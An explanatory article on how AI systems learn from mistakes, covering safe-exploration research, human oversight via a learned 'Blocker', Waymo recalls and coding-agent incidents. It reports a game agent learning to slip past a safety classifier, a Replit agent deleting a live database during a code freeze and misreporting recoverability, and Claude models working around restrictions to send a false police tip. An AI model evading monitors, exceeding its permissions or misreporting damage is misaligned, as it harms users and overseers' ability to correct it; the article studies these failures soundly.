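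When a fleet shares fixes, T is the total number of trips by all cars, not just one. If 1,000 cars make 10,000 trips each in the ten-hazard world, they have 10 accidents if they share every fix and about 10,000 if each car learns alone. In the million-hazard world, they have about 95,000 accidents with sharing and 100,000 without it. Sharing helps greatly when cars would otherwise repeat one another's mistakes, as they did in the experiments of Shperberg and colleagues, but very little when almost every mistake is new.

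A larger fleet reaches a given T sooner, but it also has its accidents sooner. At 10,000 trips a day, a fleet in the million-hazard world would take 27 years to reduce its accident rate to 37%. At a million trips a day it would take 100 days, but it would start with 10,000 accidents a day. More driving is also an inefficient way to find the remaining hazards. *Dash2Sim* (2026), on driving through roadworks, notes that each extra hour of fleet driving consists mostly of common situations, so rare ones become ever more expensive to collect. When a fleet moves to a new city, T starts again from zero for any hazards found only there. Bishop and Bloomfield describe the same effect in software, where the failure rate can jump whenever people start using a program in a new way.

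### When a fix is imperfect

All these figures assume that one accident is enough to remove a hazard. If a fix works only with probability q, the expected number of accidents on the next trip becomes

Σ p_i(1 − qp_i)^T,

and each hazard causes 1/q accidents on average before it is gone. Suppose engineers find the true cause of an accident one time in three, about as often as the diagnostic method in *TRAJDEBUG* found the critical step in failed computer tasks. The ten-hazard world then has about 30 accidents instead of 10, and its rate after 10,000 trips is 1 in 2,800 instead of 1 in 2.2 million. In the million-hazard world, the rate after 100 million trips is 72% of its starting value instead of 37%. Bishop and Bloomfield's limit rises in proportion, to three times its earlier value.

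A fix can also work but be too narrow, like a rule that covers only white lorries. If each hazard in the ten-hazard world had 100 equally common variants that each needed a separate fix, the fleet would have about 95 accidents in 10,000 trips, and by the end its accident rate would have fallen by only about 10%.

Some fixes create new hazards. If one fix in five did so, ten original hazards would lead to 12.5 accidents in the long run. Bishop and Bloomfield found that faulty fixes make little difference to the long-term limit, because engineers eventually correct the new faults too. But in the meantime, the fleet can become more dangerous. If a fix for a hazard that arises on one trip in 100 million made cars brake dangerously on one trip in 10,000, it would cancel the benefit of about 10,000 good fixes until engineers corrected it.

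## Avoiding the first catastrophe

A fleet that fixes each hazard after one accident still has that first accident. To avoid it, the fleet needs knowledge it cannot get from trial and error alone.

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen indicates which is which. An agent that always picks the same action fails if that action is the bad one, and an agent that tosses a coin fails half the time. The agent can't correct a wrong guess, whereas a car choosing between early and late merging could do so in the next round.

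A third, harmless action, such as staying parked, would let the agent avoid Hell, but it might then give up Heaven forever.

### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a related result about agents that never stop exploring. They call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if it eventually does as well as possible from whatever position it has reached, so even a car that wrecks itself on its first trip can meet this standard.

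The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. The agent must meet this standard in every environment that a computer program could simulate, so it cannot rule any of them out in advance.
2. Nobody ever resets the agent.
3. In the real environment, no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption.

Under these assumptions, every event almost surely either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that, from some point on, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with more than a negligible chance. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either perishes or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world normally has some way to destroy itself, just as a car that can drive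 can probably also crash.

The proof relies on possibilities that evidence can never exclude. Suppose a car has swerved into oncoming traffic ten times, has survived, and now plans never to do it again. In some conceivable world consistent with everything the car has seen, an eleventh swerve brings maximal reward forever. To be optimal in that world too, the car has to swerve again. The same argument applies after the eleventh swerve and every later one, so the car must keep trying everything. If each swerve has at least a 1% chance of destroying the car, its chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 swerves and at most about 0.004% after 1,000.

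One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let a person fly. The child thought this very unlikely and never tried it, but could not rule out that staying on the ground meant never getting to fly. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to rule that out.

The theorem is a reason to give up this goal, but not learning itself. Cohen and colleagues point out that a more ordinary goal, maximizing expected reward given one's beliefs, can lead an agent to stop exploring. In their example, an agent chooses at each step between an action worth 0.5 and an untested one. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the untested action never gives a reward, and that otherwise it will give a reward of 1 every time from some unknown step onwards. At the first step, one try raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so exploring is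 worthwhile. But if a try fails at step 100, the agent becomes 99% sure that the action never gives a reward. Another try would then lower its expected value to 0.46 or less, so it stops trying and will never find out if it is wrong.

Exploration is dangerous only when the agent is unsure whether an action could cause irreparable harm. A self-driving car that hasn't learned which of two ordinary streets is quicker can still have learned enough about streets in general to try both safely.

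### Where the missing knowledge can come from

Researchers usually avoid the problem with resets, simulation or a starting region that they already know to be safe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents a robotics method in which the agent starts with a cautious policy learned from a simulator or from old data. The agent explores with a bolder policy, but returns to the cautious one when the harm so far plus a pessimistic estimate of the harm to come would exceed a limit. With high probability, this keeps expected harm within the limit in every episode, though harm can still occur. The guarantee also requires the cautious policy to be safe in the real world.

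Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, assume instead that a robot starts in a region where it always has a safe action available. The robot then extends this region step by step. It adds a state only if the state appears safe, the robot can reach it safely, and the robot can return from it even if its movements are partly random. A Mars rover could explore a crater this way if it landed away from any cliff edge.

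Knowledge can also come from a person who is present while the agent learns. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. When Mentee expects to learn enough from exploring, it lets the mentor choose the actions. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but the designer must trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe.

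### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders and colleagues tested human supervision in 2017 with three Atari games. Their method had three stages:

1. For the first 4.5 hours, the agent played a slowed-down game while a person checked every action before it took effect. If an action was catastrophic, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained a neural network, which they called the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions.
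3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The Blocker scored each proposed action and blocked any that scored above a threshold. A missed catastrophe was much worse than a false alarm, so the researchers could start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent was free enough to learn the game.

The games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to forbid. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 of these forbidden outcomes in every game.

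| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 1 death per 10,000 frames, compared with 1 per 200 without oversight |

Blocking didn't seem to slow the agents' learning. For comparison, Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received a large penalty for each catastrophe but were not blocked from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agents could earn in an episode, so they could never gain by causing a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but the rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

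The fiftyfold improvement in Road Runner still left about 100 deaths per million frames. An earlier version of the Blocker had done much worse. In this game, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of an easy level. The earlier Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for 16 million frames. The agent then found another way to die, in a situation that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

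The agent got past the Blocker without planning to deceive it. It tried many actions at random, and reward reinforced those that the Blocker failed to stop. A classifier that judges 99.9% of ordinary situations correctly can therefore fail much more often once an agent is training against it, because the agent learns to seek out the remaining 0.1%. In Pong, however, where the forbidden zone was easy to recognise, the Blocker stopped every attempt by several other agents to enter it, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for doing so.

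### Why the Blocker can never retire

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a trained agent could safely continue without the Blocker by counting how often an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it chose its actions partly at random or always took the one it rated highest.

| Is the agent still learning? | How it chooses actions | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
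|---|---|---|
| Yes | Partly at random | 0.012 |
| Yes | Always the highest-rated | 0.079 |
| No | Partly at random | 0.003 |
| No | Always the highest-rated | 0 |

Removing randomness helped only when learning had stopped. While the agent was still learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues attribute this drift to catastrophic forgetting. Always taking the highest-rated action is probably worse during learning, because the agent is certain to take the catastrophic action whenever it is rated highest. An agent that has stopped learning avoids this drift, but it can't adapt to anything new.

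### How much watching it takes

The cost of human oversight depends on how many examples of catastrophes the Blocker needs. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes the Blocker needs to see, and ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

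The total was this low only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Examples of what to block are rarer with a safer agent, so if the agent had been this careful from the start, the person would have had to watch for about 110 days without a break to teach the Blocker one very simple rule.

Catastrophes that occur only late in a task cause the same problem. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching all those frames would take at least a year, and concluded that their version of the method would not scale to more complex environments. Newer agents learn from less experience, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the watching time, since an agent that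 quickly learns to avoid catastrophes also provides fewer examples of them.

One remedy is to make attempted catastrophes more common. In the experiments in *Look Before You Leap* (2021), the agent received no penalty for hitting an obstacle, so it kept trying, and it sometimes started right next to the obstacle. At 0.1 seconds per judgement, oversight took about three hours for two of the simulated tasks and five for the third. On a real road, the same method would mean repeatedly steering a car towards danger and relying on a person to stop it in time. Records of past accidents, which the paper also suggests using, would provide examples without this risk.

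Speed is a further obstacle outside games, because researchers can slow a game down but cannot slow traffic. A person took 0.8 seconds to judge one observation of Pong, and a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres in that time.

A person who blocks an agent's dangerous actions also has to recognise that they are dangerous. Cohen and colleagues think blocking is the better method when a person can do this reliably, because it interferes so little with a successful agent. But they expect complex environments to contain dangerous sequences of actions that a person would never carry out, yet would not recognise as dangerous. In that case, asking what the person would do is safer than asking whether the agent's plan is acceptable.

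### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent that asks for help only when it needs it could save its mentor a lot of time. Saunders and colleagues also suggested this, but warned that the part of the system that decides when to call a person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues worked out when such a guarantee is possible.

In one model, an agent sees its situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent never learns how risky its own actions were. It aims to survive all T steps with a probability almost as high as the mentor's, while asking for help in an ever smaller share of steps.

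The agent has to apply the mentor's answers to situations that are similar but not identical. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance(x, x′).

Here μ is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in one step, and m(x) and m(x′) are what the mentor would do in situations x and x′. If the agent acts in x as the mentor would in x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations. Suppose L is 0.001 per metre and the mentor brakes when the gap to the car ahead is 30 metres. Braking at 31 metres then adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, compared with what the mentor would do at that distance.

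Whether the assumption holds depends on how the agent measures distance. Camera images of a red and a green traffic light differ in only a few pixels but require completely different actions. Plaut and colleagues answer that a suitable measure would place the two situations far apart. The agent doesn't need to know L or how the measure works, but it must be able to tell how far the current situation is from the nearest relevant one in its memory.

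Local generalization alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the agent asks the mentor questions less and less often, its regret can approach 1 in the worst case, which means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

A numerical version of their argument shows why. Suppose a car's situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other has no risk at the edges of the section but a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The perfectly safe action varies at random from section to section, so an answer about one section gives no information about the next.

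The car makes a million decisions but may ask only 1,000 questions, so it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong. Each wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the car takes about 450,000 of them. The risks add up to about 11, which leaves the car with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

### How the algorithm decides when to ask

The solution is to assume that the mentor follows a policy simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension* of the set of policies the mentor might follow. This is the largest number of situations for which the set includes every possible way of choosing between two actions. The rule "brake if the gap is shorter than some fixed distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because no version of it brakes at 40 metres but not at 20. In the example with 10,000 sections, the dimension is 10,000,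 and it grows without limit as the number of sections increases.

If the dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in a few places, the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues works. (A stricter measure of simplicity allows any sequence of situations.) At each step, the agent does the following:

1. With a fixed probability, it asks the mentor and gives more weight to the candidate policies that would have made the same choice.
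2. Otherwise, it picks one of the candidate policies at random, according to their weights, and notes which action that policy proposes.
3. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If the situation is similar enough, the agent takes the action. If not, it asks the mentor and remembers the answer.

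Suppose the chosen policy would have the car overtake a tractor on a bend. If the mentor has overtaken only on straight roads, even the closest example is very different from this situation, so the car asks the mentor for help. Learning the mentor's policy keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the danger of each one. Together, these make the total added risk approach zero as T grows.

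The number of questions depends heavily on the *dimension* n of the situation, which is how many numbers it takes to describe it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent that runs for T steps asks questions in a fraction T^(−1/(4n+2)) of them. For a million steps, that is 10% of steps with one dimension and 72% with ten.

Examples become sparse as dimensions are added. Ten examples cover a line at intervals of a tenth of its length, but the same spacing in ten dimensions takes 10 billion. Under the guarantee, an agent in ten dimensions would need 10⁴² steps before its rate of asking the mentor for help fell to 10%. These figures show only how the guarantee scales, because they omit factors that can be large and a real agent may do better than its guarantee. But if the mentor has to answer on most steps, the agent is hardly acting on its own.

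A camera image consists of many thousands of numbers, so the method would need a much more compact description of the road that still includes everything that matters. If the description includes the distance to the car ahead but not the ice on the road, an icy bend will look familiar and the self-driving car won't ask for help.

### Earning reward as well as surviving

A car that only has to avoid catastrophe can stay parked if its mentor stays parked. In later work, Plaut and colleagues extended the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward, in environments without resets where some mistakes are permanent. They proved that any algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe in the earlier model also earns almost as much reward as the mentor. Its total regret is at most T + 1 times its regret in the earlier model.

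The proof splits the lost reward into the part from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same state and the part from ending up in worse states, such as a ditch. The agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the earlier guarantee holds for every suitable definition of catastrophe at once. One such definition counts as a catastrophe any step that leads the agent into worse states than the mentor would have reached. If the total added risk over 10,000 trips is 0.001, and a permanent mistake can ruin at most all 10,000 trips, the expected loss is only about ten trips.

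The newer algorithm also has a lower limit on how often it asks questions. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is about 3% of steps with one dimension and 53% with ten. In return, its limit on added risk is weaker with one dimension, about 0.03 instead of 0.01.

Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It would need a lot of computation, and it assumes that the agent can perfectly measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which no existing detector can do. It also starts with no data and learns only from the mentor's answers, though recordings of human driving, for example, could spare the mentor many questions. The agent also doesn't learn from near misses, as people do. Plaut and colleagues give the example of someone who recovers from serious food poisoning and is more careful with food afterward.

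### An agent with a lot to lose

Instead of measuring distances, an agent could avoid new situations because it already expects to do well without them. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) designed such an agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The title refers to pay so generous that an employee doesn't dare to leave.

The agent is a version of AIXI, an idealized learner that considers every environment a computer program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and maximizes expected reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes they could be as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore sees little to gain from trying something new and much to lose.

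A mentor takes over in two cases. The first is when the agent's expected future reward, averaged over time, falls to −1 or below. Suppose L is 999. If the agent assigns a probability of at least 0.2% to receiving −999 from now on, its expected reward is at most 0.998 − 0.002 × 999 = −1, so the mentor takes over. The second is exploration, when the mentor acts for a while at random times so that the agent can learn from the results.

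The agent is wary of new events because it can never rule out a hypothesis such as "everything stays normal until a car first drives on the pavement, and then every reward is −L". No experience from before that moment contradicts it. The simpler the event, the more weight the hypothesis has. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

the agent's own policy never causes an event before a mentor does. Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can detect the event from the agent's records and its chosen action, and C is a constant that is the same for all events. Nobody has to list the forbidden events in advance, and the mentors don't have to recognise them.

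Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the required L, so an event that takes 100 more bits to describe needs an L about 10³⁰ times as large. With an L that large, the agent hands over control at far smaller risks, so protecting against complicated catastrophes makes it extremely cautious.

Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that the agent does about as well as its best mentor, or better, except in a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. The share of time that mentors are in control also approaches zero, but it may do so slowly. With the schedule used in the proof and a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still be exploring about 70% of the time after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion. A different schedule could reduce their share sooner, but the proof would need adjusting.

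The guarantee depends on how safely the mentors act. If a mentor drives on the pavement, the agent is no longer certain to avoid doing so, and each repetition weakens the protection further. A mentor can also take over too late. Even a perfectly safe driver who receives control ten metres behind a stopped lorry at 50 km/h will hit it. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions, and they leave open how often a mentor can remain safe under these conditions.

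The agent also avoids good events that no mentor has caused, so it may never achieve anything that requires superhuman skill. It could build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop that successor. Nobody can run the agent exactly as defined, because no computer can calculate its beliefs. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks can approximate it, but they have proofs and no experiments.

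### Learning from how careful people are

A car could also learn what to avoid by watching people drive. But good drivers avoid both potholes and pedestrians, so watching them may not show how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to infer the rewards people are pursuing from their behaviour, though many different rewards fit the same behaviour. If a driver never leaves a mountain road, a penalty of 100 points for going over the edge may explain this as well as a penalty of a million.

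Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, tested this on a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one side. They used a standard method that would find the correct rewards with unlimited data. After 10,000 demonstrations by a simulated expert, the method's estimated rewards showed that the cliff was bad but greatly understated how bad.

The expert could then choose how carefully to move. At care level c, it moved in the intended direction with probability 1 − 2^(−c) and otherwise in a random direction. It lost more points for choosing a higher care level. The expert took more care near the cliff, and 100 demonstrations were enough to reveal how severe the penalty was.

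An expert's level of care indicates how large the penalty is, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose each level of care subtracts 1 point and any slip sends the expert over the cliff. Going from level 4 to level 5 lowers the chance of a slip from 1/16 to 1/32, which is worthwhile if the penalty is more than 32 points. Going on to level 6 is worthwhile only if the penalty is more than 64 points. An expert who stops at level 5 therefore reveals a penalty of between 32 and 64 points, and one who stops at level 10 reveals a penalty of between 1,024 and 2,048. If they could not choose how much care to take, both experts might walk along the same path.

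Hanslope and Aitchison repeated the test with one of themselves as the player, who could move more carefully by holding down a key for longer. Ten games were enough to show that the fall was catastrophic, although the estimates varied considerably. The evidence comes from one small grid and one player who knew the game well. The test also depended on a key that recorded care directly. A car would have to infer care from signs such as how much a driver slows down, which can mislead because drivers also slow down for speed cameras.

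Hanslope and Aitchison compare their method to the way young animals learn to fear a predator from a parent's reaction, without seeing an attack. A self-driving car could learn from people's caution around school gates without seeing a child get hurt, but it would learn nothing about dangers that people do not notice.

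## Corrected mistakes in robotaxis and software agents

Companies already run robotaxis and software agents where a mistake can do lasting harm, and public records show whether some of their corrections worked. The fullest records are about Waymo, because a US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. For a robotaxi, a recall usually means a software update.

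### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and to stay stopped until the signals end. A driver who passes the bus breaks the law even if no child is nearby. The law bans an action instead of setting an acceptable level of risk, so it should be fairly easy to turn into a rule for a robotaxi.

Waymo's cars broke this rule because it conflicted with another goal, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed them not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known problems around school buses until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as an obstacle to the bus and drove on.

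The first known case came on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring picked up the event, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. They updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December, Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, and reported 12 police citations and no collisions.

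The violations continued. In a letter that NHTSA attached to its questions to Waymo, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that an update was in place. In one of these five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, since the update did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

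That can't explain the later cases. The district had counted 24 cases by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes one more on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, Reuters reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

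At least one of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a question to a remote human assistant in Michigan: was this a school bus with active signals? The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

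Whether this was the same mistake depends on how one classifies mistakes. An engineer who sorts them by cause would call it a new one, because getting out of the bus's way was not the reason the car drove on, but a parent at the bus stop would call it a repeat. To prevent every repeat in the parent's sense, the company must both fix the software and keep a person's wrong answer from letting the car proceed, for example by requiring a second opinion whenever the cameras show a stop arm.

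Human drivers do no better at stopping for school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, and School Bus Fleet reports that officials attribute the vast majority of Austin's thousands of stop-arm violations to human drivers. But Waymo can change every car in two weeks, so it is reasonable to expect its fleet to repeat a mistake less often than the city's human drivers do.

### Freeway lanes closed for construction

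Waymo's cars have also repeatedly entered freeway lanes closed for roadworks. The table combines the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with later events described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or construction zones | Response |
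|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix, past signs that a ramp was closed | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area, between cones | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and resumed on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | California barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere |

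Waymo gave two causes for its cars entering construction zones in May. Some cars failed to recognise the zone, and some gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June update addressed both causes and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help cars that had entered one. Slowing down and remote help limit the harm if the other fixes fail, which is sensible because nobody can be sure of having found every cause.

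Eleven more entries followed in the autumn. Some may have had new causes, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles treated them as a recurring problem. The Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that the department's spokesperson cited "similar incidents" on 18 May and the presence of workers in such zones. According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), the department judged the cars a hazard despite earlier corrective actions. It was also responding to an incident on 6 November, when a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

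Waymo's ban from California freeways lasts until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also halted freeway rides in its other markets, the second such pause of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before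 it filed the recall.

Keeping cars off freeways is almost certain to stop them from entering closed freeway lanes, even if nobody knows why they do it, but it also blocks far more than that mistake. Waymo did something similar after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road, a defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while engineers developed a remedy.

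The drawback is that driverless cars collect no experience of the situation they handle badly, so Waymo will have to test its next fix in simulation, on closed courses or with a person at the wheel. Its June fix presumably passed the company's tests too, so regulators have reason to ask for better evidence.

### A low crash rate and a repeated error

In September 2026 Waymo reported that over 271 million driverless miles, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*). The company put the reduction at 82%, a figure also given in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo.

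This is the company's own analysis, but an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports it. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

These figures are consistent with the recalls. Waymo reported no collisions from the closed-lane entries in the autumn or from the school-bus violations in its first recall, so those errors don't raise its crash rate, however often they recur. Even a few dozen crashes would hardly change the average. If 24 entries into closed lanes had each injured a construction worker within those 271 million miles, Waymo's total would have risen from 185 to 209, and its reduction would have fallen from 82% to 80%.

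The two measures also have different denominators. A crash rate is calculated over all miles driven, but the risk to workers beside a closed lane depends on how often a car that reaches the cones drives past them into the lane. Suppose a robotaxi meets a closed freeway lane once in 100,000 miles and enters one such lane in 100. That is one entry per 10 million miles, which looks negligible, but at a site that 100 robotaxis pass each night, one would drive in among the workers every night on average. Waymo's July recall filing gives the number of entries but not the number of construction zones its cars avoided, so it does not show how often cars that reached a construction zone entered it.

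An average can also hide differences between places. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the insurance institute found Waymo's crash rate to be 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo expanded onto freeways only in 2025, so its overall record probably reflects city streets much more than freeways.

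In a statement about the school-bus recall, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, and added that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better". Axios quoted the statement in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

A defender of Waymo could still object that the freeway ban may injure more people than it protects if passengers switch to human drivers who crash more often. This is a serious argument, but it requires comparing the crash rates of Waymo and human drivers on freeways, and the figures combine all roads.

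The fleet's record also includes injuries. In January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), after a car hit and injured a child in Santa Monica. A low average rate doesn't show whether that crash was avoidable or could happen again.

### A deleted database

Software agents built on language models can make irreparable mistakes. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without permission. The agent still ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

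The agent then wrote that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's restore function anyway, and it worked. Because there was a backup, what looked like a catastrophe was only a costly error. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss might have become permanent, so a company should not rely on an agent's account of the damage.

The agent could erase the live data because it was developing the application on the same database the finished application used. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit also began work on a mode where the agent can discuss plans but not change code.

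Separating the databases is a stronger remedy than repeating the instruction. An agent can fail to follow a written instruction like Lemkin's freeze, but it cannot delete a live database that it has no access to. Separation works only if the agent has no other way in, such as a password left in a file.

Replit's change did nothing for users of other companies' agents, because no single company can fix all coding agents the way Waymo can fix all its cars. In the same month, Google's Gemini CLI destroyed a user's files while trying to reorganise them, as Benj Edwards described in *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data after making cascading mistakes* (2025). The agent's command to create a new folder had failed, but it went on as if the folder existed, and each file it moved there overwrote the one before. The cause was different from Replit's, but checking the result of each step before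 an action that destroys data would help in both products.

### A false tip to the police

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

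In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but a believable one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. Two months passed before anyone detected the tip and reported it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

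Anthropic considered the impact of the actions minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, the suspension is much broader than the mistake. It keeps a model under test from reaching a real police website but does not change the model's tendency to work around restrictions, which could still cause trouble wherever a model has internet access.

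Developers can't block a mistake until someone notices it, and it can recur in the meantime. The calculations of how fast accidents decline left out this delay, because they assumed that each accident led to an immediate fix. The Austin school district counted an average of 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, a mistake that goes unnoticed for two months will happen about 13 times before anyone starts looking for the cause. A larger fleet, or an agent with more users, would repeat it more often in the same period.

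Mistakes are harder to detect when they do no harm. Nobody is hurt by a tip in a spam folder, so nobody complains, whereas a crash usually leads to a police report. Near misses are therefore useful as warnings only if somebody searches for them. The Austin district had received no reports from its bus drivers and found the violations only when it reviewed footage from its bus cameras after a similar case in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

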